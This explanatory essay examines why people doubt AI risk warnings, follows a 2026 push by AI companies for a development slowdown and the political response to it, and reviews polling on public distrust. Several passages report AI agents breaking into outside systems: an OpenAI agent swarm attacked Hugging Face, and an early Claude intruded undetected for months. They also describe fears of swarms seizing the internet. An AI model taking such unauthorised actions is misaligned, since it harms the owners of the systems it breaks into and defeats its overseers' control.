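# Skepticism and cynicism about AI risk warnings, and their effect on coordinated action on AI

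## What does it mean to doubt a warning about AI?

An AI risk warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence could cause very large harm, up to human extinction. Scientists have issued such warnings, as have executives and employees of the frontier AI companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general AI models. A warning often comes with a call for restraint, a proposal to slow, pause, limit or independently check AI development. Many listeners accept neither the warning nor the proposal. They are commonly called skeptics, but their reasons differ. Some think the danger is imaginary, while others think it is real but distrust the people describing it or see no way to stop it.

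### Who has warned, and when

Elon Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Sam Altman wrote something very similar on his blog in February 2015. That December, they and several others founded OpenAI. Since then, some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from people who build it, and much of the doubt about those warnings starts from that fact.

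In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on, and in July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, had published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, according to the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*. The column also reports that Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent and that he had raised $7.3 billion to develop it.

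The Future of Life Institute published another statement in October 2025, this time against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter. In early September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that many researchers there believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Within days, the companies themselves called for a slowdown.

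### The claim, the speaker and the remedy

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient with a grave illness and recommends a drug made by a company in which the doctor owns shares. The patient can doubt the diagnosis, the doctor or the drug. The shares are a reason to get a second opinion, but they do not show that the diagnosis is wrong. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the drug might not work.

Doubts about AI warnings can be divided in the same way, into doubts about the claim, the speaker and the remedy. The claim is that the danger is real, and it depends on technical questions about what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and how they behave when nobody supervises them. Doubts about the speaker concern whether the speaker is sincere, competent and impartial. Doubts about the remedy concern whether a pause or a licence (official permission that a company would need before training a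 powerful model) would reduce the danger. Few listeners can check the technical claim themselves, so they rely on the speaker, and a doubt about the speaker easily turns into a doubt about everything the speaker said.

Research on trust helps to break down that doubt. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster and whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They traced a person's trustworthiness to three qualities, each of which can be present without the others:

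- Ability is skill within a particular domain. An engineer who knows how to train a model may know little about whether a treaty would hold.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. People judge it by past conduct, by what third parties report and by whether deeds match words. A firm that pursues profit at all costs may be perfectly consistent and still fail on this count.

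Mayer and colleagues designed the model for two individuals inside an organisation, not for a public and an industry, but one of their propositions seems to apply here too. They argued that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because the truster has no experience yet of the other's goodwill. Most people know AI executives only through the news and stay at that early stage indefinitely, so they have little to judge them by except their promises and whether they kept them.

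Dutch survey data suggest that judgement can be lopsided. *Versatile citizens* (Adriaansen, 2011) reports on 436 people who said whether they trusted their government and then picked reasons from a list. Among those with a negative view, 47 percent chose broken promises, 36 percent chose self-interest or money, and only 10 percent chose dishonesty. Among those with a positive view, 1 percent credited the government with keeping its promises. If people judge AI companies as these respondents judged their government, a company loses much more trust by breaking a safety pledge than it gains by keeping one.

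### Skepticism and cynicism

Skepticism means withholding belief in a claim until there is enough evidence for it, while cynicism means presuming that a speaker acts from self-interest, whatever the speaker says or does.

Political scientists and communication scholars distinguished skepticism from cynicism long before anyone needed the distinction for AI. In *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism*, Cappella and Jamieson (1996) feared that "healthy skepticism" in the United States had given way to "corrosive cynicism". In a later book, *Spiral of Cynicism*, they put much of the blame on reporters who cover politics as a game of strategy and neglect its substance. Citrin and Stoker's review of research on political trust separates mistrust, or doubt about whether someone is trustworthy, from distrust, a settled belief that he is not. It defines political cynicism as attributing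 politicians' actions to self-serving motives. In *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?*, Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues (2021) say that skeptics criticize competence and performance, while cynics criticize motives. Their representative survey of Germans about the news media found that cynicism was associated with lower trust and skepticism with higher trust. The survey cannot show which attitude caused the other, but it is evidence against assuming that no critic can be won over.

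The practical test is to ask what evidence would change the doubter's mind. It comes from Schyns and Nuus (2008), in *Political cynicism and social cohesion in Europe and the United States*, who took it over from the organisational researchers Kanter and Mirvis: a skeptic can come to believe in a politician's good intentions and a cynic cannot. Imagine that an AI company delays a profitable model and cites safety. A skeptic wants to know how much the delay cost and whether the model was ready anyway. A cynic calls the delay a publicity stunt, and would have called the release greed. In terms of probability, the cynic treats every act as equally likely from a sincere company and a selfish one, so no act can shift the estimate. With bare words that is often fair, since a selfish company can say anything a sincere one can. It becomes cynicism when the doubter extends it to expensive deeds. (A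 cynic may of course be right about a particular company. The trouble is that he would have no way of finding out if he were wrong.)

The test has limits, because someone may be open to evidence but never encounter any. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why we don't trust politicians (and what this means for democracy)*, Professor Gratton gives the example of a homeowner who believes that all kitchen renovators are swindlers, so never hires one and never learns whether the belief is true.

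Ordinary opinion polls don't apply the test either. In spring 2002, Cook and Gronke (2004), in *The Skeptical American*, asked the same national sample of Americans two questions about government. On the standard question, 54 percent trusted the government to do what is right "only some of the time" or almost never, which commentators usually read as a sign of public cynicism. The other question used a scale from zero (a strong expectation that government will do the wrong thing) to ten (a strong expectation that it will do the right thing). Only 23 percent placed themselves below the midpoint, and 28 percent chose the midpoint. People who gave the least trusting answer to the standard question ranged from distrustful to neutral. A pollster who asks only how much people trust AI companies will also mix people who distrust the companies with people who are neutral.

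Some researchers dispute the distinction between skepticism and cynicism. Adriaansen places trust and cynicism at opposite ends of one scale. Tsfati and Barnoy, in *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust*, object that if skepticism and cynicism were wholly separate, one person could score high on both, which seems illogical. The combination seems less illogical when the two attitudes are directed at different things, as when someone waits for better evidence about superintelligence but presumes the worst of Sam Altman.

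### Four doubters

David Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, thinks the insiders are sincere but mistaken. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he responded to Coxon's warning on 10 September. He grants that it "isn't just marketing hype" and that these researchers believe what they say. But he argues that nearly all of them belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, the researchers' agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions independently.

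This explains why people might believe in the danger even if it is not real. It does not show that the danger is unreal, since people also come to agree because they have seen the same evidence. It also fits some of the people giving warnings badly. Hinton, for example, came to the subject through decades of academic work on neural networks. The technical argument comes from the computer scientist Cal Newport, an ally whom Karpf cites. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that simply enlarging today's language models will not produce one. One reader replied, without giving a source, that frontier models had gone from scoring under 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in early 2026 to solving it completely by September. Another reader answered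 that benchmarks measure contained knowledge and not raw intelligence. This is a dispute among skeptics about which evidence should count.

Besides doubting the claim, Karpf expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever suits them and to drop any promise once it becomes inconvenient. This comes close to cynicism about the leaders, though he is only skeptical about their staff. He calls voluntary slowdowns unenforceable. He would have favoured strong regulation under a Harris administration but expects nothing sensible from the Trump administration. Although he rejects the warning outright, he still wants the industry slowed, through local fights over data centres and through the shift of power he expects when the investment bubble bursts.

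Other doubters accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the companies. Karpf describes people who reason that if even insiders say things have got out of hand, outsiders have more reason to slow or stop the work, and he credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with making this case well. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these people think the companies have ability but lack benevolence or integrity. Newport has a similar mistrust, though he expects less severe harm, with "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He says the OpenAI experiments behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were negligent, and he wants outsiders to intervene. Further warnings will not win these doubters' trust, but inspection by someone the companies do not pay might.

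Some people think the warnings are a ploy. Karpf quotes the newsletter writer Ryan Broderick, who says "the AI industry wants us to keep talking about AI like this", and cites the columnist Matt Levine's remark that a technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, made the milder point that optimists and pessimists about AI both put their own work at the centre of the universe. A company can profit from a warning that it did not issue for profit, and Karpf himself treats the hype as a by-product. Someone who infers a ploy from a company's documents or conduct is still a skeptic, because better documents could change their mind. Coxon's resignation tests the idea that warnings are a ploy, because he gave up a large salary to speak. Karpf replied that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job, in AI safety, within a week,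 which is a prediction that events can prove wrong.

The fourth kind of doubter accepts the danger and may well respect the people who describe it, but considers restraint impossible. The reader who cited ARC-AGI-3 against Newport argued this way about one kind of risky experiment. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have to test AI agents that work for long stretches without supervision, because competitors, criminals or states will use such agents anyway. More proof of the danger doesn't persuade doubters of this kind that restraint is possible, and it may make them keener to stay ahead. They would need to see a rival stop and have a way to check that it had.

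### Why restraint needs coordination

His worry is well founded. A company that pauses alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and the danger hardly shrinks, because the rivals keep building. A country that restrains its own companies faces the same problem with other countries. Every party might prefer a common pause to a race and still refuse to go first, which game theorists call an assurance game. Karpf thinks AI executives are especially badly placed to escape this situation because each has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company getting there first, and certainly before China.

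Parties in this position do not have to trust one another to cooperate. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate without trust when outside controls would punish deceit, when little is at stake, or when the other side has its own reasons to do what they want. Because a great deal is at stake in AI, cooperation without trust would have to rest on controls or matching motives. If inspectors can see what runs in a rival's data centres and a regulator can impose a heavy penalty, a company can distrust the rival and still pause.

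Doubters also warn that those controls could be subject to regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry, or its largest firms, shape the rules for their own benefit. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries commonly seek regulation and that it works mainly to their advantage. For example, if the safety tests and paperwork for a licence to train large AI models cost tens of millions of dollars, OpenAI could pay and a small competitor could not, so the requirement would protect OpenAI from competition despite the expense. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith. A regulator without its own experts relies on the industry's, and a company that sincerely fears AI will tend to recommend the precautions it already takes, so one can worry about capture without being a cynic. According to Karpf, the insiders want the industry to regulate itself or,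 at a minimum, want its leaders to reach accords that governments then adopt and enforce. He objects that the leaders would abandon their promises. Such accords would also be open to capture, because the rivals would be writing the outside controls meant to restrain them.

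## What happened when AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026?

Over three weeks in September 2026, a researcher's resignation became world news, leading figures at four rival AI companies backed some kind of slowdown, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord that set no limit on the pace of development. By early December, Congress had not passed a law to slow frontier AI. Many commentators suspected the companies' motives, but a good number of them wanted tougher rules than the companies had proposed. The officials who refused to legislate mostly gave reasons other than suspicion of the companies.

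### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He feared self-improving systems that might arrive by the end of the decade. The Israeli news site ynet noted in *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* that he did not think existing models could kill everyone.

According to Axios, his warning had 142 million views on the social network X within about a day and a half. Better-known people had said much the same to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The employees' letter of July 2026, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, did not draw this much attention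 either, though its more than 1,100 signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centres in the months before, so Coxon found an audience that already disliked the industry. By September, more than 70 percent opposed having one built near them. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry but had since moved to pause or restrict construction. The other explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

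The replies from Coxon's colleagues are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Coxon while still working there. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both know the company from the inside, although Karpf's objection that such researchers have talked one another into their views also applies to them.

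Politicians from both American parties responded within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had long argued for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

### What Amodei asked for

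On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of a swarm of 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems during a test. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

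His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei named METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
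2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, embedded evaluators. Evaluators do not slow AI development themselves, but they would let a rival or a regulator check whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. This makes the first step useful to people who distrust AI companies, if the second step follows.

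Amodei wanted a slowdown, not a halt. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he now hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures against China he supported alongside the slowdown, including restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

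Three of his rivals expressed support within days. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward". Rishabh Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, treats this as an unusual convergence, and it was, but the three men had different measures in mind. Altman made a firm promise only about evaluators. Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide body that would test models before release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, and that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new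 capabilities from the public.

Musk's version leaves out Amodei's first concern, which is recursive self-improvement. That could continue at full speed, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

### The doubtful replies

President Trump called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, and wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country already had. He argued that whoever won in AI would win altogether, so the country must not slow down. A headline in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quoted him calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy".

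A president can act as a guardrail only if he learns of the danger in time. The week Amodei's essay came out, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Claude had broken into outside systems in January, and that the company had not noticed until August. Even a strong president could not have stopped a break-in that the developer itself had missed for seven months.

Vice President JD Vance threw the demand back at the companies. They already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, he argued, and "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". He also remarked that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", a phrase that TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* took for its headline. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made the argument more fully in a reply to Amodei. The easiest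 way not to build superintelligence, he wrote, was for the companies to agree not to build it, and to demand their preferred regulations as the price "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system". (His words appear in an unsigned article on an Argentine site, Formosa Deportiva's *Too little, too late*.)

Sacks had found a real weakness, because if Amodei believed what he wrote, Anthropic could have delayed something that same weekend. ynet observed that Amodei had not named a single launch that the company would postpone. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Sacks's remedy was for the companies to settle the matter among themselves, and antitrust law exists to prevent the largest companies in an industry from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei had asked for government support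 partly for that reason. As an official, Sacks needed to tell the companies whether they were allowed to make such an agreement.

Other critics focused on what the companies stood to gain. *National Review*'s editors wrote that they "remain suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", since Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government entrenched them as something like public utilities. They added that a slowdown under federal control would give China the lead. ynet thought that a leading company might profit from rules that made it more expensive for others to catch up, though it said this complicated the warnings without cancelling them. *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial in India's Business Standard, said the executives' sudden restraint looked like "performative virtue signalling" because they had spoken up only after Coxon's post went viral. Albergotti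 (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, pointed to the expense of the race, which he thought might not be the best sales pitch.

Business Standard's argument from timing is weaker than it looks. The executives did follow Coxon, but two months earlier more than a thousand people inside the companies had asked for tools to pace development. The events of that week may explain why Amodei published when he did, but they don't show that he invented the concern.

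Some people who shared these suspicions wanted a slowdown anyway. The Irish Times column calls it natural and reasonable to ask what the executives are after, and suggests they may want to escape a ruinously expensive race, form a cosy cartel with captured regulators, forestall outside regulation, or seem important to national security. It still supports the slowdown, arguing that when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, caution is rational whoever recommends it. It adds that governments rightly regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which can also do great harm.

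In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. He preferred outside regulation, which changes companies' incentives. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, convened a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

Two AI scientists thought the plan was too weak. Stuart Russell called it "completely backwards" to choose a slower pace and hope that safety research would keep up. He wanted regulators to set safety requirements first and allow further progress only when a company met them, as they do with new medicines. David Krueger, an AI professor and safety campaigner, called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. Russell's criticism does not depend on anyone's motives, and it identifies a gap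 in the September essay, because a fixed delay does not guarantee that the extra time will produce results.

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* also saw a hidden purpose in the proposal, calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge about technological barriers had some basis in the text, since Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips.

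### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them, were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

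- It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. All of these commitments are voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

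The accord covers most of the first step of Amodei's plan and a little of the second. It gives outsiders a role, but an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as intended may see much less than an evaluator who has an employee's access and can follow a training run from the start. The companies' meetings on standards resemble the coordination Amodei wanted, but without its limits on the rate of progress.

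The accord's terms suited companies that had disliked the idea of a slowdown. Two weeks earlier, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) had reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The accord's opening principle was that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each laboratory's work.

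*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump described the arrangement as self-policing. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says he had now apparently gone in the other direction. The signatories concede in their text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, that lawmakers might later have good reason to make the four layers compulsory.

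### From October to December

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due in 120 days, in early February 2027. During Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit in late September, the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of Amodei's third step. The hotline lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it commits neither to building AI more slowly.

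The companies moved at different speeds. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay and Pichai had signed the accord. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic did more. On 30 November, shortly after its shares began trading, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. And it had barred any new model that advances the frontier from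 helping to build later models during its first 14 days, except in safety work.

The complaint that nobody had delayed a model was fair in September but no longer true by December. The delay was a modest six weeks, though Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He also presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic could drop them if Google pulled ahead.

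Amodei now asked Congress for a law, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. The law would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies could not use a new model to help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, several times longer than under Anthropic's own rule. Companies whose models passed certain capability thresholds could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety, which is close to what Russell had demanded in September. Amodei left it to an expert agency to set the thresholds.

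Two of Amodei's conditions bear on the fear of regulatory capture. The law would apply only to frontier companies, sparing small ones the expense, and it would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. A company that wanted weak federal rules to shield it from strict state ones would be unlikely to ask for the second condition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules. He also objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. The exemption for small companies only partly answers the first objection, because a start-up that grew into a rival would face the full burden just as it began to compete. The second objection holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic. An agency that can stop a training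 run has great power over the industry, and Amodei's principles need to include a way to keep it honest.

Others thought he had asked for too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", but granted that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests. This is a skeptic's judgement because it depends on what the company did in each case.

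### Why no binding law followed

We can estimate how much suspicion mattered by supposing that Trump, Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had all been certain that Amodei was sincere. Trump would still have thought the danger a hoax, since sincere people can be wrong, and he would still have wanted to beat China. Johnson would still have had the reasons he stated, which were that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushing into regulation would mean losing the race to China.

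Rivalry with China is therefore the best-documented cause. Officials did not invent it to answer Amodei, since the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already saying in the week of Coxon's resignation that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Amodei himself called China the toughest dilemma, and later estimated that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-sided slowdown of "a year or two" could erase that lead.

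But competition with China only partly explains the White House's response. It is a reason not to slow down, and a much weaker reason not to make the accord's audits compulsory. Six companies had already promised to carry out the audits, so a legal duty would have slowed them down only slightly more, and it would have bound any company tempted to skip the audits to get ahead. The decision not to require even the audits also reflected the administration's general preference for cooperation over regulation, which Vance stated openly.

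That preference also makes the administration's suspicion look partly like a pretext. Sacks warned in September that the companies were holding the public to ransom, and about two weeks later the president he advises accepted the same companies' promise to police themselves. Someone who really distrusts an industry doesn't usually conclude that it should supervise itself. A more charitable reading is that an official might distrust companies specifically when they ask for regulation, because they can use it to gain an advantage over competitors, and see little harm in a voluntary promise. That worry about regulatory capture is coherent, but it applies only to rules the companies want. The companies didn't propose the Sanders–Casar ban, and Amodei opposes stopping development, yet Congress had not passed the ban either. Nobody outside the White House can know what Sacks or Vance privately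 believed, so the charge of pretext remains an inference from how they treated the companies before and after.

In other cases, suspicion was a genuine reason. *National Review* applied a general rule about market leaders who ask for regulation, and Le Pogam named the clause he feared. Suspicion also helped divide those who wanted federal action, because people who might have supported Amodei's plan did not want him in charge of it. Some of them, like Krueger and Casar, would have asked for a ban or a moratorium anyway because they thought the danger justified one. If these groups had united, they might have put more pressure on Congress, but they would still have needed the consent of a Speaker and a president who opposed new rules.

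The influence of money is harder to measure, because officials seldom give it as a reason. Business Standard cites an estimate that major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds during the year, equal to 68 percent of new long-term borrowing by the US Treasury. A government that depends on this investment for growth has a motive not to restrict it. Commercial pressure certainly helps to explain why the companies did not slow down together. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security Newswire, recalls how Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, and argues that the competition in AI is fiercer. It is much less clear whether lobbying also stopped a law in these three months. Some of the industry's largest companies publicly asked for rules that other companies resisted, and public statements are poor evidence of what lobbyists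 say in private.

Congress also had little time. Coxon resigned exactly eight weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, and Congress rarely writes a law on a new and technical subject so quickly, even when its leaders agree. House Democrats demanded that Speaker Johnson cancel a planned recess to pass AI regulations, and the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a compulsory "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down. Johnson argued that the industry could regulate itself. If lack of time had been the main obstacle, he would probably have promised a later vote. Lack of time explains why there was no law by December, but Johnson's answer suggests that more time alone would not have produced one.

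Suspicion may have done more harm between the United States and China than within Washington. American officials would not slow down because they expected China to take advantage, and *Global Times* presented the proposed slowdown as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for export controls made that accusation easier to believe, but without it he would have had even less chance of persuading an administration that feared losing its lead.

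## Do people who distrust AI companies also doubt the danger?

At least in the United States, most people who distrust AI companies do not doubt the danger. The clearest evidence comes from a poll that Quinnipiac University conducted on 24–27 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It also reports that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 percent wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

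### How far fear and distrust overlap

In Quinnipiac's poll, the shares of respondents who were afraid and who distrusted the companies' leaders add up to 147 percent (73 plus 74), so at least 47 percent must have been both afraid and distrustful. That is nearly two-thirds of everyone who distrusted the leaders. The real share could be much higher, and sampling error could move the minimum by a few points. By the same arithmetic, at least a third of respondents were afraid, distrustful and in favour of independent standards. Their position is roughly that of the Irish Times columnist who questioned the executives' motives but supported the slowdown.

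A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, combined fear and distrust in one question. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. People with that worry must think both that serious harm is possible and that the companies' precautions fall short, though "serious harm" covers much more than extinction. On the companies' call for a slowdown, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, which leaves about a third without a view.

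CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and respondents tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slowdown. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent prioritized safe and responsible development and 23 percent prioritized staying ahead of the rest of the world. The officials who cited China in September were appealing to a goal that most Americans share but seem to rank below safety.

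### What people think the companies want

Quinnipiac's figures don't reveal why people distrust AI executives, who might strike them as greedy or merely careless. In June the polling company Verasight asked about motives more directly. It questioned 1,690 adults online on 18–19 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. As Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) records, the pollsters told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for the AI industry, and offered them four views of those proposals:

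- 43 percent said the proposals were "primarily designed to benefit the companies", by favouring established players and blocking competition.
- 9 percent said they were "primarily designed to protect the public".
- 15 percent thought that public interest and self-interest counted equally.
- 33 percent were not sure or did not have enough information.

The most popular answer is close to a definition of regulatory capture, and some respondents may never have thought of that argument before reading it in Verasight's question. Verasight also didn't say which companies or proposals it meant. Even so, nearly two-thirds of those who gave an opinion chose self-interest. The third of respondents who couldn't judge were skeptics in the basic sense that they withheld judgment.

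Most people who were suspicious of the proposals still supported regulation. In the whole sample, 89 percent wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment, so at least three-quarters of the suspicious respondents must have wanted this too. Across the sample, 81 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Another question found that 85 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI systems that "humans can no longer control or shut down", so at least about two-thirds of the suspicious group must have shared that concern. Amodei later asked for both outside testing and a power to block releases. Many people would probably have welcomed those measures while doubting his motives for proposing them.

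A poll for Politico came closer to asking whether the warnings are sincere. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay appeared. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. Another 26 percent thought such statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

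This result looks much more favorable to the companies than Verasight's 9 percent, but the questions differ. Someone can think Amodei honestly fears AI and still expect the rules he recommends to suit Anthropic. Coxon's resignation between the two polls may also have changed some minds.

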